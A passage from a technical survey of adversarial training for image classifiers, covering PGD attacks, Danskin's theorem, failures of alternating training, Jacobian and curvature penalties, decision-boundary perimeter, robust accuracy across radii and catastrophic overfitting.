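f(δ) = |a₁·δ| + … + |aₙ·δ| − c,

with c a constant. Since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), one hidden layer of 2n ReLUs is enough. The highest value of the sum in the ball is ε times the length of the longest vector of the form ±a₁ ± a₂ … ± aₙ, so the attacker has to find the best choice of signs. Now take any graph, with one vector per node and one coordinate per link. For each link, put 1 in the vector of one end, −1 in the vector of the other and 0 in the rest. The squared length of the signed sum is then four times the number of links whose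 ends have opposite signs. Maximising it means dividing the nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is the max-cut problem, a classic NP-hard problem.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst networks anyone could build. Trained networks might be easier to attack, and to look for evidence of this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD about 100,000 times from random points around test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They plotted 200 of these runs for each of five images per dataset. In both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the loss rose steadily and soon levelled off, and the final values for a given image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The end points were nearly as far apart as random points would be, so the runs had not all reached the same maximum. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much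 higher losses than PGD does.

The experiment used ℓ∞ cubes rather than ℓ2 balls. Also, similar loss values across runs need not be close to the true maximum. If PGD reaches a higher peak from more than 1.5% of starting points, 200 restarts will probably find it, but they will probably miss a peak that PGD reaches from a much smaller fraction. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks with much higher loss may exist.

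Johnson and Rim show that repeated PGD can miss many ℓ2 adversarial perturbations. They attacked an ordinarily trained MNIST network at a relative radius of 0.1, using 20 runs of 1,000 PGD steps. PGD succeeded on 9.79% of images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01%, so PGD missed at least 65% of the vulnerable images. Adversarially trained networks may behave better, but this result is a reason not to treat agreement among PGD runs as proof that the search has succeeded.

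### Why training updates on the attacked image

After the attack, the program treats δ as a constant and updates the parameters to lower the loss at x + δ. This update doesn't account for the fact that changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which it is correct to treat δ as a constant.

Write the robust loss of one example as

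φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ),

with S the ball and g(θ, δ) the loss at x + δ. Assume that g is continuous and differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously in both θ and δ. The theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the parameters move in a direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over all worst perturbations δ* of h · ∇g(θ, δ*).

Here ∇g is the gradient with respect to θ alone. If only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of the robust loss is ∇g(θ, δ*), which the program computes.

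We can check this on the linear classifier, whose robust loss for label +1 depends on w through −w·x + ε‖w‖. The gradient of this expression is −(x − εw/‖w‖), or −(0.7, 0.1) for the numbers above. If we instead hold the worst perturbation δ fixed, the loss depends on w through −w·(x + δ), whose gradient, −(x + δ), is also −(0.7, 0.1).

Deep networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. ReLUs have a kink at zero, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks make up a negligible share of all points, and that training should never land exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a more general version of the theorem, which allows kinks but still requires a perturbation that attains the maximum.

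That requirement is harder to satisfy, because PGD may stop at a lower peak. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply for this reason, although adversarial training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue that the update still makes progress, because a lower peak is the highest point of some smaller region around it. The theorem therefore holds for an attacker confined to that region, and the update lowers the loss there, but the loss elsewhere in the ball may rise.

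Ties between worst perturbations cause a different problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that if δ is any worst perturbation and the gradient there is not zero, a small step against that gradient lowers the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed with a counterexample that the corollary is false. Cevher, one of the co-authors, teaches a very small one:

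φ(θ) = max over −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1 of θδ = |θ|.

At θ = 0 every δ gives zero, so every δ is a worst case. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and the update lowers θ to, say, −0.1, which raises the robust loss from 0 to 0.1. The proof of the corollary fails because it shows that the loss rises along the gradient and concludes that it falls in the opposite direction. At a kink such as the one in |θ|, the loss can rise in both directions.

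*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that training can halt if the search returns a poor perturbation. In the same example, the worst perturbation at θ = 2 is δ = 1. If the search stops at δ = 0 instead, the gradient is zero and θ does not change.

When two perturbations tie for worst in a network, reducing the loss on one can raise the loss on the other. Suppose their parameter gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −1). A small step of size η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by η, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step against (1, 0), which is one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second, lowers both losses by η. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for such combinations. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes DDi as collecting a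 finite set of adversarial examples for the same input, then finding the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

Exact ties may be rare at the start of training, but lowering the largest of several losses tends to bring it level with the others, so training can create near-ties. Correcting for them has not brought a clear benefit, though. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early on, and more stably, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales a network's internal values). With ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Mądry and colleagues also saw the loss on attacked training images fall consistently in their ℓ∞ runs. The flaw in the corollary invalidates a proof that the method works,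 but there is little sign that the flaw explains the method's failures.

### When taking turns fails

The theorem concerns a single update. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbations for the current model, and the defender then fits the best model to the perturbed data. The paper proves that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

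The attacker can change each input feature by up to ε, as under the ℓ∞ norm. Take a feature that averages 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with ε = 0.3. If the model gives it a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.1 and 0.1. Their signs are now reversed, so the defender's best reply is a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the averages to 0.5 and −0.5 instead, and the defender makes the weight positive again. With enough such features and strong enough regularisation, the weights never converge. In an experiment on synthetic data, the resulting model classified every clean test point correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero.

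A stable outcome, or equilibrium, does exist. If the attacker shifts the averages by only 0.2, to zero, the defender has no reason to use the feature. Once the defender gives the feature zero weight, the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every such equilibrium gives the same classifier, which ignores all the features the attacker can reverse.

Alternating between attacking the model and refitting it can fail under the ℓ2 norm too. Let the two class averages be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with the same round spread of points about each, and let ε = 0.75. The best direction for w is (1, 0), which leaves the averages a distance of 1 from the boundary, out of the attacker's reach. But if w starts 10° away from this direction, fitting each new model to the last attack turns w to −26°, then 46°, and then back and forth between about −48° and 48°. At 48° the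 averages are only 0.67 from the boundary, so the attacker can push them across. In this example, the alternation settles only if ε is below half the distance from the averages to the best boundary.

The remedy is to stop fully training the model against each fixed set of adversarial examples. Balcan and colleagues instead substitute the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimise the result directly, which they prove gives a robust classifier in their setting. For a linear model, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient of this combined loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the attacked inputs. Recomputing the attack after every small update is therefore equivalent to minimising the combined loss, apart from some jitter in weights near zero, and programs normally run adversarial training this way. The result is a good argument against training for long on stale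 adversarial examples, but a weaker one against the usual loop. For a deep network, neither approach is guaranteed to converge, because the robust loss is not convex.

### Is a high loss the right target?

An attacker wants a wrong prediction, but PGD is usually run to find a high cross-entropy loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that these aims can conflict.

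| Perturbation | Correct label | Strongest wrong label | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy returns A and misses the error at B. This cannot happen with two labels, because the loss then rises exactly when the wrong label's score rises relative to the correct label's.

Robey and colleagues give the attacker and the defender different objectives. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong label, maximising that label's score minus the correct label's score, and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If the largest possible difference is positive, the perturbation that achieves it causes an error. If it is zero or below, no perturbation in the ball makes a wrong label score higher than the correct one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the perturbed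 input. The game is no longer zero-sum, since one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), needs nine searches per CIFAR-10 image instead of one, and each search can still get stuck at a local maximum below the highest one.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, training a ResNet-18 with 10 attack steps. The table gives accuracy for the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and for the last one. The test attack, APGD, is a PGD variant that adapts its step size.

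| Training attack | Clean, best | Clean, last | Under APGD, best | Under APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71% | 83.21% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA | 85.37% | 85.30% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

Changing the attacker's objective made almost no difference to robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. With further training, the PGD-trained model lost robustness on test images, while the BETA-trained model lost hardly any. The BETA-trained model's clean accuracy was also about two points higher. These gains are useful, but they aren't evidence that ordinary adversarial training usually goes wrong because of perturbations like A.

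If the maximum cross-entropy loss over the ball is below ln 2, the model makes no errors anywhere in the ball. Robey and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that using cross-entropy both to find the perturbation and to train the model voids all guarantees. This bound requires finding the true maximum, but the guarantee for their own method, BETA, also depends on an exact search.

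### Training without the search

Johnson and Rim divide the alternatives that need less computation into three groups: those that reuse computation from one update to the next, those that take fewer attack steps, and those that replace the search with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes near each image. The second group includes one-step training, in which the model can suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks. The earlier methods in all three groups still compute gradients with respect to the input, but Johnson and Rim's own method, published in August 2026, does not.

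It starts from an algebraic identity. Let z be the vector of values entering a layer of ReLUs, and let |z| be the same vector with every minus sign removed. The layer's output is then

(z + |z|)/2 = z − v(v·z),

with v a vector of length 1 in the direction of z − |z|. For z = (3, −4, −3), v is (0, −0.8, −0.6), v·z is 5, and the output is (3, 0, 0), as it should be. Each ReLU layer thus subtracts the part of z that lies along a single direction. Applying the identity to every layer turns the network into a fixed linear part plus a correction that depends on the image but has few independent directions, at most one per ReLU layer.

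To test whether attacks use these directions, Johnson and Rim took successful ℓ2 perturbations of an ordinarily trained MNIST network at a relative radius of 0.1. The correction had seven directions in a 784-dimensional input space. Removing those seven from every perturbation lowered the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

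One training method takes what each ReLU layer changed, passes it through the remaining layers with the ReLUs switched off, and gets a vector of changes to the output scores. It multiplies this vector by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the network's scores, and penalises the network if its prediction changes or becomes less certain. This needs extra forward computation but no attack. A pass through the data takes 12.7 seconds, compared with about 13.4 for 3-step PGD and 110.5 for 40-step PGD.

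The next table gives robust accuracy on MNIST under ℓ2 AutoAttack. The absolute radii assume an image of length 9.2.

| Relative radius | Absolute radius | Ordinary training | No input gradients | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.09 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 0.18 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.050 | 0.46 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
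| 0.075 | 0.69 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.100 | 0.92 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 1.38 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches 3-step PGD up to a relative radius of 0.02, but ordinary training already reaches 98.63% there, and all three defences improve on it by less than half a point. The results at larger radii are more informative. The method surprisingly recovers much of the robustness of PGD training without any search, but 3-step PGD takes almost the same amount of computation and does better at every radius from 0.025 upwards. Johnson and Rim expect their method to do less well at larger radii because its directions describe the network close to the clean image, and a larger perturbation switches more ReLUs on or off. They tested the method only on MNIST and do not claim that it would work as well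 on larger images.

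## What does the training change in a neural network?

A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around almost any image, because no ReLU switches on or off there. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that, within such a region, one form of ℓ2 adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the network for amplifying small changes to its input.

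### The Jacobian and its largest singular value

Let f(x) be the vector of scores for image x, with one entry per label. The Jacobian J is the matrix of slopes of these scores: its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which score i changes as input coordinate j increases. As long as x + δ stays in the linear region around x,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ.

The largest singular value of J, called its spectral norm and written σ, is the greatest length that Jδ can have when δ has length 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can therefore move the scores by a distance of at most εσ. The attacker reaches this maximum by perturbing the image along the dominant singular vector, the input direction that J stretches most.

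For example, a network with two inputs and two labels might have a Jacobian with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). A step of length 1 along (1, 0) changes the scores by (2, −1), a distance of 2.24. A step of the same length along (0.71, 0.71) changes them by (2.83, 0). No step of that length changes them more, so σ = 2.83. A step of length 1 at a right angle to this, along (0.71, −0.71), changes the scores by only 1.41.

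How much amplification a network can tolerate depends on how far the correct label's score is ahead of the others. A lead is the difference between two scores, so moving the scores by a distance s changes it by at most √2 s. If the correct label leads every other label by at least m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2σ) can change the prediction, provided that the perturbed input stays in the linear region. In the example, a lead of 4 means that no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the prediction.

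### How PGD finds the dominant singular vector

The theorem concerns an attack that maximises how far the scores move, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂, rather than the cross-entropy loss. The argument for ℓ2 attacks has four steps.

1. Inside the linear region, the attack's loss is ‖Jδ‖₂.
2. The gradient of this loss with respect to δ points along JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. A forward pass through the network gives Jδ, and a backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ.
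3. PGD adds a step of length α in this direction and shrinks the result to length ε. If α is huge, the step swamps the old perturbation, and the new one is εJᵀJδ/‖JᵀJδ‖₂.
4. Repeating this update is the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the dominant singular vector. Each round multiplies the part of δ along every singular vector by the square of its singular value, so the part along the dominant one soon outweighs the rest.

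The attack's loss then reaches εσ. Roth and colleagues train on the ordinary loss plus λ times the attack's loss, so the training minimises the average of

L(θ, x, y) + λεσ(x),

with σ(x) the largest singular value of the Jacobian at training image x.

The table shows the power method applied to the example. The squared singular values are 8 and 2, so each round divides the ratio of the unwanted part of δ to the dominant part by four.

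| Round | Direction of δ | Angle to dominant vector | Stretch ‖Jδ‖/‖δ‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 45.0° | 2.24 |
| 1 | (0.86, 0.51) | 14.0° | 2.77 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.66) | 3.6° | 2.82 |
| 3 | (0.72, 0.70) | 0.9° | 2.83 |

The theorem assumes that the attack uses this loss on the scores, that the whole ball lies in one linear region, and that the step size is infinite. The last assumption matters least, because smaller steps lead to the same direction more slowly. In this example, ten steps of 0.2ε, the setting in Roth and colleagues' experiments, end 12.6° from the dominant vector and achieve 98% of the maximum stretch.

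They prove the same result for combinations of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ2 case is unusually easy to compute, whereas finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, even for a linear network, if the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget and the loss still measures score changes in ℓ2. If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget and the loss is the largest change in any single score, the penalty is the length of the longest row of J. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) tested that penalty on a WideResNet and reported better generalisation and robustness on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two datasets of small photographs.

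### What changes with cross-entropy

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs inputs to increase the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀ(p − e), where J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the input, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and e has a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. This attack favours changes that lower the correct label's score and raise the scores of the most probable wrong labels, while the attack in the theorem gives all changes in the scores equal weight.

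If the first label in the example is correct, the cross-entropy attack moves the input along (−3, −1), 27° away from the dominant singular direction. This reduces the correct label's lead by 3.16 per unit of distance, compared with 2.83 along the dominant direction, even though the dominant direction moves the scores furthest.

For very small ε, adversarial training is approximately ordinary training with an added penalty of ε times the length of the input gradient, as Bungert and Stinson (2022) explain in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*. Under cross-entropy, that length is at most σ‖p − e‖₂, so the penalty is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, unless σ is very large. The penalty in Roth and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, does not shrink as the model becomes more confident.

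Roth and colleagues argue that penalising the input gradient cannot protect well against multi-step attacks, because a single backward pass is usually a poor approximation to the dominant singular vector. Other results suggest that a network can gain much of the benefit of adversarial training without computing that vector. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) found such a penalty competitive with adversarial training. Wang (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, reports 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a gradient penalty, compared with 56% for three-step PGD training, with 60% of the computation. That comparison used ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalty worked well only in networks with smooth activations instead of ReLUs.

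### Local and global penalties

An older method penalises the spectral norms of the network's weight matrices, which limits σ for all inputs at once. A ReLU layer passes each value on or replaces it with zero, so it cannot increase the length of a small change, and the spectral norm of J is therefore at most the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. This method takes little compute because one round of the power method per parameter update serves every image. The local penalty needs several rounds for each image and takes as much compute as PGD training.

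A global bound covers test images too, but it can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 1/3, and the next multiplies them by 1/3 and 3. Together they leave positive inputs unchanged, and σ is at most 1 everywhere, but the bound, which is the product of the layers' spectral norms, is 9. With five such pairs in a row, σ is still at most 1, but the bound is 59,049.

Roth and colleagues add that even an exact global limit would penalise sensitivity in the wrong places. An ideal robust classifier's scores are almost constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. A global limit restricts those sharp changes, while a local penalty does not. However, the local penalty constrains the network only at the training images, so low sensitivity at a test image depends on generalisation.

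### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues compared both penalties with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They used a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger WideResNet, and attacked them with ten-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The ℓ2 radius was 1.75, but they rescaled each image to zero mean and unit variance. If the radius applies to the rescaled images, it corresponds to roughly 0.4 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The WideResNet's clean accuracy is close to the 90.83% of MadryLab's model trained at 0.5, which fits this reading.

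They chose the strength of each penalty to give about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy, 7-layer network | Clean accuracy, WideResNet | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% | falls to almost zero by the training radius |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | 91.8% | much higher |
| Local penalty | 84.6% | 91.3% | about the same as adversarial training |
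| Global penalty | 81.5% | not reported | little better than ordinary training |

Adversarial training and the local penalty gave similar accuracy across the range of attack radii. Both strongly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, measured at 200 test images, whereas the global penalty left them almost unchanged. In all the trained networks, adversarial perturbations pointed mainly along the dominant singular vectors, as the theorem predicts, though less closely as the perturbations grew. Training on mixtures of the two objectives in different proportions gave similar results.

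This agreement is good evidence that the link holds outside the theorem's conditions, since these attacks used cross-entropy and finite steps. It is weaker evidence that the Jacobian at the clean image determines robustness out to the full radius. Roth and colleagues applied the local penalty by finding the dominant singular vector v at the clean image and penalising the squared distance between f(x + εv) and f(x), with ε = 1.75. That penalty depends on the network's scores at the edge of the ball, as adversarial training does.

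The two methods also enlarged the linear regions around test images, so more ReLUs kept their original on or off state after a perturbation of a given size. Neither method had this effect around random points far from any real image. The effect therefore occurs mostly near the data, including around some images outside the training set.

### How far does the linear approximation reach?

The theorem requires the whole ball to lie within one linear region, but Roth and colleagues argue that it holds approximately as long as the Jacobian changes little. To test this, they measured the distance between the network's actual response to a perturbation and the response predicted by the Jacobian, using the features just before the final layer. This error stayed small up to about the training radius for adversarially trained networks, even in adversarial directions, but grew much faster for ordinary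 networks.

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, using a relative measure. They recorded the distance at which the response first differs from the linear prediction by more than about 10% in squared length or about 26° in direction. They applied this to the ImageNet ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had trained at ℓ2 radii from 0.03 to 5. Along random directions, the median distance was always between 0.20 and 0.23 brightness steps per coordinate (an ℓ2 length of 0.30 to 0.35), about the same as without adversarial training. For a model trained at radius 3, the linear approximation therefore fails at about a tenth of the radius along these directions.

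These findings are compatible, because adversarial training also makes the predicted movement much smaller. For example, if an ordinary network's features move by 10t + 5t² at distance t, and an adversarially trained network's by 0.1t + 0.05t², then at t = 0.2 both move 10% further than the linear prediction, but the absolute error is 0.2 in the first network and 0.002 in the second. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the predicted movement along random directions was about 41 times smaller after training at the largest radius than after ordinary training. The actual movement shrank less. At its peak, it was about 26 times the prediction after training at the largest radius, compared with 1.6 times after ordinary training, although these peaks occurred well beyond the usual attack radii.

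Along the dominant singular vector, the linear approximation fails even sooner in ordinary networks. For most images, an ordinary ResNet-50 departed from its linear prediction at an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 or less, the smallest distance that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured. At a distance of 1.8, the features of all seven ordinary networks in their main comparison typically moved less than a fifth as far as predicted. The largest singular value can greatly overestimate how far a real perturbation moves the features.

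Linearisation can also make a network look safer than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive an ℓ2 bound that takes the curvature of the loss into account. Let c be the increase in loss needed to cause an error, g the length of the input gradient and ν the largest curvature. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the nearest error is at least

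(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

away. With c = g = 1, the linear prediction is a distance of 1. A curvature of 4 reduces the bound to 0.5, and a curvature of 12 reduces it to 0.33. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a few extra epochs of adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature around CIFAR-10 images. To test whether low curvature causes robustness, they trained networks with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. They describe the two methods as on par, which somewhat overstates the penalty's performance given the seven-point gap, but the penalty clearly produced much of the robustness.

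Adversarial training alone does not guarantee low curvature. Qin, Martens and Gowal (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, warn that training against weak attacks can make the loss highly non-linear around the training images, which makes the remaining errors hard for gradient-based attacks to find. They penalised departures from linearity directly, and their network reached 47% accuracy on ImageNet under a strong attack at ℓ∞ radius 4/255.

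### The perimeter of the decision region

Another account of adversarial training needs no linear approximation, but it covers only two classes and a loss that counts errors. Let A be the region of inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1. An attacker with radius ε can cause an error on every example that the classifier already gets wrong, and on every correctly classified example less than ε from the boundary of A. (This treats the ball as open, leaving out perturbations of length exactly ε.) Therefore

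robust error = clean error + share of correct examples within ε of the boundary.

In *The geometry of adversarial training in binary classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2023) write the second term as ε times a "nonlocal perimeter" of A. A longer boundary usually has more examples near it. For data spread evenly over a unit square, a straight boundary across the middle has 10% of the examples within ε = 0.05. A zigzag boundary at 45° is 1.41 times as long and has about 14% within that distance, if its teeth are large compared with ε. Teeth much smaller than ε add as much length but hardly any nearby examples, which is why the perimeter is nonlocal.

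Bungert and Stinson prove that, as ε approaches zero, the nonlocal perimeter converges to an ordinary perimeter weighted by the data density along the boundary, if that density is continuous. Among classifiers with equally low clean error, adversarial training with a small radius therefore favours short boundaries through regions with little data.

At larger radii, the objective also removes thin shapes. If part of A is too narrow to contain a ball of radius ε, the attacker can push any example out of it. Bungert and colleagues prove that reassigning such parts to the other class never raises the robust error. For ℓ2 attacks, they also prove that at least one optimal region has a smooth boundary with no corners, even if the best clean classifier has a ragged one.

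The formula holds at every radius, but a large ε can make robust classification impossible. Bungert and colleagues give an example with one point of each class, at −1 and 1 on a line. If ε is between 1 and 2, the balls of radius ε around the two points overlap. A classifier can give each input in the overlap only one label, so its robust error is at least 50%, no better than if it gave every input the same label.

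These results also describe the best of all possible decision regions, but a neural network can represent only some regions, and training with cross-entropy may not find the best one. With a finite training set, the penalty is zero if every training example is more than ε from the boundary, regardless of where else the boundary runs.

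## Is the network robust everywhere inside the ball?

Each update in adversarial training lowers the loss at one point per ball, and with ℓ2 PGD that point is usually on the surface, but the objective requires a low loss at every point of the ball. The balls around an image are nested, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can use every perturbation available to an attacker with a budget of 0.1. A network that makes no error within 0.5 of an image therefore makes none within 0.1, and true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows.

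Measured robust accuracy can rise with the radius, although true robust accuracy cannot. Suppose an attack fools a network on 60% of images at radius 0.1 but only 30% at radius 0.5. Those 60% have errors within 0.1 and therefore within 0.5, so the attack at the larger radius missed at least half of the vulnerable images. The higher accuracy at radius 0.5 shows that the attack failed, and the network is not robust there. Measured accuracy that falls as the radius grows is weaker evidence about the attack's quality, because an attack can miss errors at every radius.

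Training on the surface would be enough if the loss were convex in the input, because a convex function reaches its maximum over a ball on the surface. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, plotted the loss around CIFAR-10 training images along the directions of highest and lowest curvature. The loss did not look convex after one epoch of one-step training, but it did after ten. Plots along two directions out of 3,072 cannot establish convexity throughout a ball, but they include the direction of lowest curvature, where the loss is most likely to curve downward.

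### Why random points reveal so little

Testing the network at random points of the ball reveals little about its robustness near the centre, because nearly all of them lie close to the surface, as PGD's random starting points do. For a CIFAR-10 image, the share of the volume within 0.9ε of the centre is 0.9^3,072, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹, so a uniform sample will in practice never contain such a point.

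Choosing the length of each perturbation first and then a random direction solves this problem, but perturbations in random directions rarely change the network's prediction. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat. A random perturbation of length r typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about r/√d, which is 0.009 for r = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. If the boundary is 0.1 away, an attacker can cross it with a fifth of the allowed length, while a random perturbation of length 0.5 crosses it with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

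The factor √d also applies beyond flat boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) cites earlier theory showing that the ratio of the random noise a classifier tolerates to its smallest ℓ2 adversarial perturbation grows like √d, for linear classifiers and for more general ones.

The useful evidence about the ball comes from attacks, because even a badly restricted search is far more informative than random sampling. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can search freely, but only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation this attacker can find is about √(d/m) times the true minimum. With m at 1% of d, or about 31 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is only 10.

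### How accuracy falls with the radius

A plot of robust accuracy against radius shows how the network's robust radii are distributed, since accuracy at radius ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a robust radius above ε. In 2019, MadryLab's *robustness* library published such figures for ℓ2-trained ResNet-50s, attacking each model separately at each radius with PGD. For ImageNet, under 20 steps:

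| Test radius (ℓ2) | Ordinary training | Trained at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.13% | 57.90% |
| 0.5 | 3.35% | 54.42% |
| 1 | 0.44% | 50.67% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 43.04% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 35.16% |

The adversarially trained model loses between 7.0 and 7.9 points of accuracy per unit of distance over the whole range. Its accuracy does not drop suddenly near the centre, where errors would appear if training had fixed only the surface of the ball. Using 100 attack steps instead of 20 lowered its accuracy by at most 0.07 points.

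The CIFAR-10 figures compare several training radii:

| Test radius (ℓ2) | Ordinary training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 92.77% | 90.83% | 81.62% |
| 0.25 | 8.66% | 81.21% | 82.34% | 75.53% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 62.30% | 70.17% | 68.63% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 21.18% | 40.47% | 52.72% |
| 2 | 0.00% | 0.58% | 5.23% | 18.59% |

The network keeps some robustness beyond its training radius. The model trained at 0.5 still classifies 40% of images correctly at radius 1, and linear interpolation between its results at 0.5 and 1 gives a median robust radius of about 0.84. Training at a radius larger than the test radius can also help. At test radius 0.25, the model trained at 0.5 does slightly better than the one trained at 0.25. The choice of training radius matters more at large test radii. Training at 1 instead of 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points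 at test radius 0.5 and raises it by 12 points at test radius 1. MadryLab did not tune the training settings and expected tuning to add a few points.

In the more recent *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured the whole curve of accuracy against radius at once. They used minimum-distance attacks, which search for the shortest perturbation that causes an error instead of the worst one at a fixed radius. They ran several of these attacks on each of 1,000 images and kept the shortest successful perturbation for each. The accuracy at any ε is the fraction of images whose perturbation is longer than ε, so the curve can never rise with the radius.

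Their 30 models include an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network from MadryLab's library, presumably the one trained at radius 0.5. At that radius, their strongest combination of attacks left it with 70.4% accuracy, and AutoAttack left it with 70.3%. Both are close to the 70.17% that 20-step PGD gave on the full test set in 2019, so seven years of better attacks have hardly changed the estimate for this network.

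The attack combination lowered ℓ2 accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on 13 models that were not used to design it. None of these models was trained on ℓ2 attacks, and the differences were largest, at up to 4.8 points, on ImageNet models trained under ℓ∞ and tested at ℓ2 radius 3. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained only on ℓ2 attacks, the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points at radius 0.5. AutoAttack therefore seems to find nearly all the errors that gradient-based search can find in ℓ2-trained networks at this radius, and to miss more in other settings.

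Comparing models at a single radius can still be misleading. At ℓ2 radius 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks scored 71.1% under AutoAttack, and one trained on a mixture of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks scored 58.9%, but their order reverses at larger radii. Across the radii that Scionis and colleagues tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

### Catastrophic overfitting

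One-step adversarial training can produce a network that withstands the attack at full distance but misclassifies points closer to the image, a failure that the nested balls rule out for a robust network. The attack moves the full distance in a single step, and training lowers the loss at the endpoint. It can do this by making the network correct along the whole step, or by bending the loss so that the endpoint is classified correctly but some points before it are not. For example, the correct label's lead might be 2 at the image, −1 a fifth of the way along the step and 1 at the end. The one-step attack tests only the endpoint, so training does not penalise the error in between.

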